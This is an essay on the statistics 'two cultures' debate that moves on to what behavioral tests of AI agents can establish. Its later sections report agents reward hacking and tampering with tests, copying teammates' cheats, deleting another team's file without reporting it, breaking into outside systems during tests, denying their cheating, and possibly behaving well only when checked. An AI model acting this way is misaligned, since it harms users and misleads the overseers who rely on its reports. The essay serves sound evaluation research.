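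## How did the dispute in statistics settle?

Prediction is usually said to have won, and much evidence supports this. By 2021, when *Observational Studies* reprinted Breiman's paper, many of his proposals had become ordinary practice. Mentch and Hooker, who teach the paper, wrote that most of their students cannot see why it was ever controversial. Statistical papers now routinely report errors on a test set, which Breiman had complained were missing. Random forests, his favorite method, did best overall when Fernández-Delgado and colleagues compared 179 classifiers on 121 datasets in 2014. Even Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me."

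But statisticians kept using data models. *Comments on "Two Cultures"* (He and Wang, 2021) reports that the phrase "prediction error" appeared in 16 articles in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1998–2000 and 86 in 2018–2020, while "logistic regression" rose from 79 articles to 138. These counts don't show how writers used the phrases, but they look more like an addition to statistics than a replacement of one culture by the other. Mentch and Hooker called "Breiman won" simplistic, because the research that brought algorithms into statistics also showed the limits of putting prediction first.

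Mukhopadhyay and Wang (2020), in *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled*, thought instead that the division between the cultures had grown steadily, especially since the rise of deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Both views may be right, since methods can merge while the people who develop them grow apart. Mentch and Hooker themselves knew of very little work by statisticians on deep learning, although it had produced the previous decade's largest gains in accuracy.

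Most of these writers agreed that the method should depend on the question. Forecasting who will fall ill, measuring what a drug does and finding the genes behind a disease are different problems. A low error on a test set shows only that the forecasts are good.

### The common task framework

Prediction advanced fastest where researchers agreed on how to measure performance. David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, credited much of the success of predictive modeling to what the computational linguist Mark Liberman had called the common task framework. As *50 Years of Data Science* (Donoho, 2017) describes it, competitors all try to infer a prediction rule from a public training dataset, which contains measurements and the correct label for every case. A referee then runs each rule on test data the competitors have never seen and automatically reports its accuracy. Donoho called this framework,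 combined with a culture of predictive modeling, the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

Such an arrangement would speed up research because a researcher with a new idea can find out quickly and with little effort whether it helps, and everyone else can see which ideas are worth copying. The framework also answers part of Efron's 2001 objection that new methods always look better than old ones, because the inventor of a method doesn't choose the data or the score, and rivals tune their own methods. Hoadley's worry about analysts who peek at the test sample also becomes much less of a concern, provided that competitors can't submit so many entries that they can work out the answers from their scores.

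Explanations are harder to check than predictions. An organizer can test predictions against the withheld outcomes of a thousand patients, but can't test explanations of a treatment's effect the same way, because usually nobody knows the true effect. Kass makes a similar point about statistical methods in general, that analysts never get firm evidence that a particular analysis of real data was justified. They can usefully check whether a method recovers the truth from simulated data, where they know the truth, though the simulation is itself a model.

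The framework has limits even for prediction. Efron noted that the leading entries in these contests often differ by very little, and nobody can tell whether some untried algorithm would do much better, because there is no theory of the best possible prediction. McCormick (2021) makes a more basic complaint in *The "given data" paradigm undermines both cultures*, that data modelers and algorithmic modelers both start from data somebody hands them. Contestants can't go back and ask how the organizers collected the cases.

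He and Wang give an example of the harm this can do. A neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had reportedly outperformed radiologists. A later study found that it relied partly on features specific to the hospital that took the X-ray, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. This shortcut would raise the network's score on a hidden test set from the same hospitals.

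### Explaining and predicting

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argued that much of the confusion came from treating explanation and prediction as the same aim. She uses "explaining" to mean testing a hypothesis about causes and "predicting" to mean forecasting new observations. Researchers in many fields assumed that a model good at one must be good at the other. She and Otto Koppius reviewed 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of those had built or tested a predictive model properly.

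The two aims come apart in the arithmetic of error. The expected squared error of a prediction for a new case is a sum:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation in the response that would remain even if the analyst knew the true equation. Bias is the gap between the truth and the fitted model's average prediction over many repetitions of the study. It arises when the model has the wrong form or leaves something out. Variance measures how much the fitted prediction varies from one sample to the next. An analyst who wants to explain tries to remove bias so that the fitted equation matches the theory, while one who wants to predict cares only about the total error and will accept some bias in exchange for a larger drop in variance.

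For example, suppose that the true equation is *y* = *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + ε, the noise has a variance of 1, and the analyst has 20 observations. The two predictors are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of zero and an average square of 1. Each estimated coefficient then adds 1/20, or 0.05, to the average variance of the predictions. Leaving out *x*<sub>2</sub> removes that 0.05 but adds an average squared bias of *b*<sub>2</sub>². The smaller model therefore predicts better when *b*<sub>2</sub>² is less than 0.05, which is when *b*<sub>2</sub> is between about −0.22 and 0.22.

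| Fitted model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both predictors | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> only, when *b*<sub>2</sub> is 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.06 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> only, when *b*<sub>2</sub> is 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.30 |

In the second row, *x*<sub>2</sub> affects the response, but a model that omits it predicts better. With 2,000 observations the threshold falls to about 0.022, so an analyst with more data can keep weaker predictors without making predictions worse. Under Shmueli's general condition, the threshold rises when the data are noisier or the predictors are correlated with each other.

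This is a problem for Breiman's argument that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data, because here the more accurate model is the false one. Mentch and Hooker report that adding columns of pure noise to the data can also make a random forest more accurate, sometimes dramatically, when the real signal is weak. The improvement is real, so a group of meaningless variables will pass a significance test for whether they improve the predictions. The most accurate model may therefore leave out a variable that matters in nature and include others that don't.

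Shmueli wanted scientists to report both how well a model explains and how well it predicts, as separate qualities. A good predictor can serve as a benchmark for a theory, because if an opaque algorithm forecasts far better than the theory does, the theory is probably missing something. She also pointed out that a wrong explanation can still be useful. Navigators went on using Ptolemy's astronomy long after scientists had shown it to be false.

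### Efron's three tasks

In a 2020 paper, Efron distinguished prediction from estimation, which describes how the response depends on the inputs, and from attribution, which identifies the individual inputs that matter. He suspected that prediction is the easiest of the three.

One of his illustrations compares the mean and the median of 25 measurements from a bell-shaped distribution. The median's expected squared error is 57 percent larger than the mean's when estimating the distribution's true center, but only 2 percent larger when predicting the next measurement. Nearly all the prediction error comes from noise in the new measurement, which neither method can reduce, so a rather poor estimate can predict almost as well as a better one.

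Attribution is even harder. Efron considered an idealized study in which a few genes are informative about a disease and very many are irrelevant. Accurate prediction requires the number of informative genes to grow only as fast as the square root of the number of irrelevant ones, because an algorithm can combine many weak signals. Attribution requires it to grow as fast as the number of irrelevant genes itself, because each informative gene must be identified individually.

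He then showed the difference in real data, from a study that measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of them with prostate cancer. A random forest trained on a random half of the men misclassified one of the other 51. Efron deleted the 348 genes this forest had used and grew a new forest, which made no errors. The new forest used 364 other genes, and when he deleted those too, a third forest made one error.

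The three forests have no genes in common and predict about equally well, which is an extreme form of the Rashomon effect. A list of important genes from a single forest may therefore be of little use to a biologist. The lasso, a form of regression that keeps only a few strong variables, predicted worse, making 13 errors on the same test set. But when it was fitted to all 102 men, it picked out 29 genes that differed strongly between patients and healthy men.

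Efron also trained the models on the 51 men with the lowest ID numbers and tested them on the 51 with the highest. Each half had the same numbers of patients and healthy men as before. The forest's errors rose from one to 12, or from 2 to 24 percent. Boosting, which adds up many very small trees, went from two errors to 14. Efron suspected that the researchers had enrolled the men roughly in order of ID number and that their procedure had changed slightly over time. A random split hides such changes by spreading them evenly over both halves. He wrote that he would hesitate to recommend the forest's rule to a friend worried about prostate cancer.

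Cox had made this objection to Breiman in general terms, and this study gave a specific example. Efron went further and conjectured that algorithms built from many weak signals are especially vulnerable, because weak signals may be short-lived. His evidence for this is thin. His comparison was a logistic regression that predicted deaths among sick newborns. Its error rose only from 20 to 22 percent on the following year's babies, but it was applied to a different hospital problem, with 11 variables instead of thousands.

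Efron found "no clear winners or losers" overall. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020) replied in *Discussion of Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution by Bradley Efron* that they accepted many of his arguments but saw more of a continuum between old and new methods. The lasso, which Tibshirani invented, supports their view. It produces an ordinary linear equation, as a data modeler would want, but an algorithm selects the variables.

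### Algorithms in the service of other questions

A study of migrating birds that Mentch and Hooker helped carry out shows how the approaches can work together. The researchers wanted to know whether daily temperature affects when tree swallows leave the northeastern coast of the United States in the fall. They used 25,727 reports by amateur birdwatchers from six wildlife refuges. Migration depends on place, season and landscape in complicated ways, so they modeled it with ensembles of decision trees rather than an equation.

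They replaced each temperature with its difference from the average for that place and date, because shuffling the temperatures themselves, as Breiman would have done, would have created very warm December days and chilly August ones. They then grew one ensemble on the real differences and another on shuffled ones, and tested whether the two gave different predictions. The test relied on theorems, proved since 2016, about how much a forest's predictions vary from sample to sample. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect at four of the six refuges.

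Cox's question about medical X-rays was of a harder kind, because it asked what would happen if somebody intervened. A method called double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018, lets black boxes help with such questions. In its simplest version, the analyst assumes that

*y* = θ*d* + *g*(*x*) + ε

where *y* is the outcome, *d* the treatment, *x* all the other recorded variables and θ the effect of the treatment. The function *g* can be as complicated as nature likes, and the analyst never has to write it down.

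Suppose that an economist wants to know whether a training course raises pay. People who take the course may differ from those who don't in age, schooling and earlier earnings. The economist uses one algorithm to predict pay from these variables, ignoring the course, and another to predict who takes the course. Call the predictions *ℓ̂*(*x*) and *m̂*(*x*). Subtracting them from what actually happened leaves two sets of residuals, and the estimated effect is the slope of one on the other:

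θ̂ = Σ (*d*<sub>i</sub> − *m̂*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)) (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *ℓ̂*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)) / Σ (*d*<sub>i</sub> − *m̂*(*x*<sub>i</sub>))²

For example, suppose someone had a predicted 40 percent chance of taking the course and took it. Their treatment residual is 1 - 0.4, or 0.6. If they earned $1,200 more than predicted, and the ratio of earnings residual to treatment residual was the same for everyone else, the estimated effect would be $1,200 / 0.6, or $2,000.

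Using two predictions reduces bias because the bias of the estimate then depends only on the product of their errors. If both predictions are off by about 0.1, on a scale where the outcome and treatment vary by about 1, the bias is around 0.01, which is about the size of the ordinary sampling error with 10,000 people. With one prediction alone, the bias could be nearer 0.1.

The economist also has to predict each person's pay with an algorithm that wasn't trained on that person's data. A flexible algorithm partly memorizes its training data, so the residuals would otherwise be too small. To prevent this, the economist uses cross-fitting, which means splitting the data into, say, five parts, predicting each part with algorithms trained on the other four, and pooling the residuals. The split is the same as in Breiman's cross-validation, but its purpose here is to keep memorization from shrinking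 the residuals, not to produce a score.

To interpret the estimate as causal, the economist must still make two assumptions. The first, which statisticians call unconfoundedness, is that no unrecorded variable influences both pay and the choice to take the course. If ambitious people are more likely to enroll and would have earned more anyway, the estimate will include the effect of ambition. A test set would not reveal this problem, because both algorithms could still predict as well as the recorded variables allow. The second assumption, overlap, is that people of every kind have some chance of taking the course and some chance of not taking it. Otherwise, the economist would have nobody to compare some people with. The economist also cannot rely on predictive accuracy to choose the variables in *x*. A person's job title a year after the course would improve the forecast of pay, but the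 course may have changed it, and including it would then hide part of the course's effect.

The method can also fail even when the causal assumptions hold. Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, simulated data with a known true effect, then estimated that effect with a method closely related to double machine learning. It predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment and uses the residuals to correct the difference between the two predictions. They used random forests for all the predictions, with separate samples for fitting and estimating, and checked how often a 95 percent confidence interval contained the true effect.

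| Simulated data | 1,000 people | 2,000 people | 6,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, 2 variables | 83.5% | 89.5% | 94% |
| First design, 20 variables | 56.6% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| Second design, 200 variables | 18.5% | 7% | 0.1% |

The intervals were nearly right with two variables and a large sample, but with 200 variables more data made them worse, because the estimates clustered more tightly around a wrong value. Bradic and Zhu suspected that forests learn too slowly for the product of the two errors to shrink as fast as the theory requires, but they wrote that the reasons were still unknown. They thought that Breiman had been right in 2001 and that prediction was no longer enough. Their simulation supports the second point, since an economist who chose random forests for their good record as predictors would have had no warning that the intervals were wrong.

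### Accurate models that are also simple

Rudin argues that the Rashomon effect undercuts the Occam dilemma, starting from noise in the data. When outcomes are noisy, complicated models generalize badly, so the analyst has to restrict the search to simpler ones, and a larger share of these do about equally well. If this set of good models is broad, it contains whole neighborhoods of similar functions, which often include a simpler one. For instance, a smooth curve may run close enough to a wiggly one to predict just as well. The argument is consistent with Shmueli's calculation, in which leaving variables out of a model hurts prediction less when the data are noisy.

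Some of Rudin's evidence comes from her work, starting in 2007, on New York City's power grid. Her team had to predict fires and explosions in manholes from dispatchers' notes and from cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. But the engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate. Rudin also cites Hoadley's credit scores and newer experiments on credit data in which interpretable models again matched black boxes. She also points to programs that can now find an accurate small decision tree in seconds or minutes, or list every good one for a dataset.

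Rudin uses the term "simple model" more broadly than Breiman did, to include models that add up a separate curve for each variable. In such a model, the risk that a person will commit another crime can fall with age and then level off, which a linear equation doesn't allow.

Some results from medicine seem to go against Rudin's view. In a heart disease study that He and Wang describe, a deep learning model scored up to 0.94 for women and 0.96 for men, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. A standard survival model, of the type Cox invented, reached only 0.79 and 0.75. But the study compared deep learning with a conventional regression, not with the carefully optimized simple models that Rudin recommends, so it doesn't show how much of the gap those models could close.

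Rudin limits her claim to noisy data, which people usually keep in tables. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in computer vision and language, and she explains this by saying that these problems are not noisy, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Her explanation fits object recognition better than it fits today's language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. The next piece is often uncertain, yet no simple model comes close to matching them. The more likely obstacle for language is the other condition in her argument, that a simple function has to be able to approximate the complicated one.

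A simple model can predict well without describing the causes of what it predicts. Rudin notes that past crimes help predict future crimes but don't cause them. To find out which variables matter, she prefers to measure their importance across all the good models for a dataset, over many random resamplings of the data, so that the answer doesn't depend on which model an analyst picked.

### Disagreements that remained in 2021

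Kass was the sharpest of the dissenters. He granted that Breiman had raised a loud and timely alarm, but he thought that putting prediction first treated one part of science as the whole. Cross-validation assumes that new cases will be like the test cases, which he found reasonable in much of business and technology but "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings." Neuroscientists, for example, trust a finding when it is repeated in other laboratories, with other recording devices and sometimes in other species.

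He also thought that Breiman had held data models to an impossible standard by treating them as claims about how nature produces the data. His counterexample is a 1964 study of the *Federalist* papers, the essays that argued for ratifying the US Constitution. Historians disputed whether Hamilton or Madison had written 12 of them. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace modeled how often each man used 165 words, as if the counts came from a standard probability distribution. They knew that nobody writes that way, and they spent much of a book checking how the false assumptions could have misled them. The evidence for Madison was still decisive for ten papers and strong for the other two.

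Zhao (2021), in *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, was more sympathetic to Breiman but thought his division had outlived its use. For Zhao, the important division was between analysts who begin with a problem and those who begin with a technique. At a free statistics clinic in Cambridge, clients would ask him how to fit a certain model to their data. When he asked why they wanted that model, they often said a supervisor had told them to use it. If he suggested a better one, they were rarely interested, because no ready-made software existed for it. Some of his contemporaries had replaced linear regression with neural networks as their default, which repeats the habit Breiman had criticized. Zhao estimated that about 2 percent of statisticians studied causal inference in 2016, the same share that worked on algorithmic models in 2001.

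Others wanted more categories. In *Reasoning Using Data*, Baiocchi and Rodu (2021) replaced the two cultures with three kinds of reasoning. The first rests on the design of a study, such as a randomized trial, and the second rests on a model. They called the third, newer kind outcome reasoning, and thought Breiman had been describing it without fully realizing it. In *Breiman's two cultures*, Miller, Foti and Fox (2021) argued that Breiman had overlooked models built from scientific theory, such as equations for how a disease spreads or how the body handles sugar. They had tried to forecast blood glucose for people with type 1 diabetes. Models trained only on past data often predicted a large rise in glucose after a large dose of insulin, even though insulin lowers glucose. This was presumably because people take more insulin when they eat more, and eating raises glucose.

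A simulator based on physiology got the direction right but was too rigid for real patients, whose sensitivity to insulin changes through the day and who make mistakes in their food diaries. Miller and colleagues kept the simulator's equations but used a neural network to adjust the simulator's settings over time. The hybrid was flexible, but it still had to account for changes in glucose through food and insulin.

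Scientific equations don't guarantee reliable conclusions either. Zhao describes an early Oxford study of COVID-19 that used a standard epidemic model and assumed that only 0.1 percent of people were at risk of severe disease. The study concluded that half of the British population might already have caught the virus by March 19, 2020. Zhao thought data from China and Italy had already ruled out the 0.1 percent assumption. Miller and colleagues cite a hybrid model of the pandemic meant to measure the effects of school closures, lockdowns and other policies. A later simulation study found the model too flexible to separate those effects reliably. Choosing between the remaining explanations would have required stronger assumptions or better data.

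## What can a behavioral test of an AI system establish?

A behavioral evaluation tests an AI system roughly as a test set tests a statistical model, except that someone usually has to invent the cases. Breiman could take test cases from data he already had, but someone testing whether an AI agent will cheat seldom has a sample of the work users will give it.

### From a behavior to a rate

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker publicly records how models behave on 17 safety benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and covers 20 models.

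Evaluators first have to choose a behavior and define it. One example is reward hacking, a kind of cheating in which an agent earns a good score without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines reward hacking to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. A program can detect tampering by checking whether the agent changed the scorer's files, but somebody has to judge whether an action undermined a goal, because that depends on what the user wanted.

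Next, the evaluators build scenarios in which the agent could cheat but also has an honest option. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios across 11 environments. In one, a user asks the agent to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers' tools reuse. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of models' training data, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether they are fair or realistic.

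The evaluators then run each scenario several times, because a language model generates its words partly at random and may act differently each time. Gray Swan runs every variant of a scenario five times.

Someone must also grade the transcripts, which record what the agent wrote and did. There are usually too many for people to read, so evaluators often use a program or another language model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming problems: tests hidden from the agent, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model as judge. When the results were checked against human reviews, the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection very little.

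The last step is to report a rate. Gray Swan takes the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan and Faisal give these results, among others:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
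| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the models near the top of the table is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the difference between 4 percent and 60 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

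An average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon could have reached 8.0 percent by cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or by cheating in 8 percent of the runs in every scenario. In the first case, most users would never see a problem, but anyone whose work resembled the two bad scenarios would see it constantly. A low rate of one kind of misbehavior also doesn't imply a low rate of another. Claude Opus 5 gave no misleading reports on Zhang and colleagues' simulated errands, but it cheated in about one in seven of Gray Swan's runs.

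### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a model passes every run. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily stay out of a short test. If the model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, an evaluator sets this chance to 5 percent and solves for *p*:

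(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the test would have had a more than 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Evaluators can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate allowed | Failures allowed in ten million uses |
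|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be much lower or even zero. Three thousand clean runs would be reassuring for an everyday fault such as a badly formatted table, but not for a failure that could do serious damage even once. To lower the limit to one expected failure, a developer would need three times as many clean test runs as there will be uses. If one run fails and the developer retrains the model to fix the fault, the count strictly has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different model.

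Evaluators can learn more from each run by testing situations in which the model is especially likely to fail. If a model were 100 times as likely to fail in a stressful scenario as in ordinary use, 3,000 clean runs in that scenario would provide as much evidence as 300,000 clean runs in ordinary use. But the factor of 100 is usually a guess, because measuring it would require knowing how often the model fails in ordinary use, which is what the evaluators were trying to find out.

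The 3/*n* limit also holds only if the runs are independent, the grader catches every failure, and the test cases are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the model.

### Repeated runs and missed failures

Five runs of the same scenario are not five independent trials, since a model that behaves well the first time will probably do so again. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of runs:

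effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario. Suppose a test runs each of 25 scenarios five times and finds no failures. If the 125 runs were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2.4 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much information as about 42 independent runs, and the limit rises to about 7 percent. If the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, the repeats add no information, and the limit is about 12 percent. New scenarios are therefore more informative than extra runs of old ones, though they take more work to write.

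The limit also rises if the grader misses failures. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*sn*), so 3,000 apparently clean runs with a grader that catches half of failures allow a failure rate of up to 0.2 percent instead of 0.1. This assumes that the grader misses failures at random, but it may miss the ones that an agent has hidden best, which are probably the ones that matter most. False alarms inflate the measured failure rate. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest runs would give a perfectly honest model a worse score than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent.

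Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used two stages of grading to study cheating by programming agents. A fixed program flagged suspicious code. Language models then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest, without being told which condition the agent had been in. In the first experiment, only 78 percent of the flags were correct. After Vaid revised the program, at least 99 percent were correct in the next six experiments. A submission counted as cheating only if the program flagged it and a language model agreed, so the procedure guarded better against false alarms than against missed cheating.

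The amount of cheating found in a behavioral test can depend heavily on how closely graders check the transcripts. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 transcripts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that, with the ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Earlier audits of Cybench, a widely used set of such exercises, had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. The 0.3 percent isn't directly comparable with the other two figures, which are shares of successes, but such a wide gap suggests that earlier auditors may have missed a good deal of cheating. Counting these passes also makes the models look more capable, since they passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average but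 only 26.1 percent without cheating.

### When use differs from the test

More runs and better graders don't help if the test cases are unlike the conditions of use, which was Cox's objection to Breiman. Vaid's study shows how small the difference can be. It consisted of 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed one test. The instructions told agents not to write code that treated the test cases specially, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

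When agents worked alone, 4 of 60 (7 percent) cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

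An evaluator who had tested this model only on its own would have reported 7 percent. A thousand more runs would have made that estimate more precise but no closer to 94 percent.

Even in the first round, when the record was empty and agents could not see any teammates' work, 33 percent of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence was true and gave no permission to cheat, and a developer could include a similar one in a real system without much thought.

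Even when another AI agent reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 percent if the system had already accepted it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. The failures were not independent, so a developer can't predict their number by multiplying one agent's failure rate by the number of agents. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

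The study doesn't show how often such a chain would start in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view. By the 3/*n* rule, that would put its cheating rate below about 3.6 percent. On Gray Swan's scenarios, the same model cheated in 4.1 percent of runs. The two results are compatible because they come from different sets of tasks, and neither set is a random sample of what users will ask for.

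How often a model cheats on a test can depend on how hard the tasks are. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The researchers suggest that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If they are right, a test made up of tasks a model can solve will understate how often it cheats on tasks it can't, and users are likely to give it some of those.

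Developers can also make a test less representative by training on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in an alignment test raised the score on that test, but the models did no better on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked better and cut the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. A high score on the first test could therefore come from a model that had learned to behave better or from one that had learned to score well on that kind of test.

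Keeping the scenarios private, as Gray Swan does, protects against a model that has memorized the answers. It gives less protection against training on scenarios of the same type, which a developer can write without seeing the originals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that when companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, it's hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

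### What testing does well

A failure is much stronger evidence than a clean record. An evaluator can conclude from a single transcript of a model breaking into a real computer system that the model will sometimes do this, without assuming independence or random sampling. The conclusion is also directly about the behavior people worry about. If an agent deletes a team's file from a build cache, the team has lost the file regardless of what the agent was computing.

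Testers have found serious faults in this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The rate of about one in five is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary users should expect, but the runs do show that the model would take such actions when nothing stopped it.

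Old test records can reveal faults too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search overlooked, in which the model had also been online. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. One case from January 2026 had been in the records unnoticed until August.

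Behavioral tests need only black-box access, so Gray Swan could run models from rival companies, including closed ones, through the same 25 scenarios. In July 2026, AISI similarly tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Such comparisons can be right even if the test is unrealistic. If the scenarios are more tempting than ordinary work, they will probably raise every model's rate. The order of the models may still be right, but this isn't guaranteed. Vaid found OpenAI's models much more likely to copy a cheat than Claude Opus 5.5, but cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The two studies tested different model versions, so the reversal could come from the models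 or from the tasks.

Evaluators can use the same tests to try out remedies. When Kouremetis gave the models a detailed list of forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more under the warnings, which could only be learned by testing them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment removed 87.7 percent of the cheating without making agents less successful at their tasks.

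An evaluator can change one part of the input at a time and learn something about causes without looking inside the model. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it in 96 percent of cases when it was marked as accepted by the system, and in 68 percent when an added line marked the acceptance as reversed by an audit. So the label itself affected what the agents did. These experiments don't fully explain why. The agents may have treated acceptance as permission, or the accepted cheat may simply have shown them a method that passes. Many agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the method matters too.

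To look for the permission effect inside a small open model, Vaid used a probe that detected statements allowing cheating. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, and most of the experiments used a different model, so the probe adds only a little to the evidence from the labels.

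### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also use test results to argue that a model is safe enough to use, which is much harder than finding a fault. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in the previous report to "low."

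Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that the misbehavior it already knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misbehavior. The most difficult claim is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, on how it trained these models, and on the results of its alignment assessment.

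In Anthropic's wording, two of the four arguments each make hidden misalignment "unlikely," and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely." Together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely." This again assumes independence, now between arguments instead of runs. The combined conclusion is reasonable if the four arguments could fail for different reasons, but much weaker if one problem could defeat several of them at once. A model that behaved well whenever anyone was checking might do that, since it could have fooled both the assessment and the people who drew lessons from earlier models.

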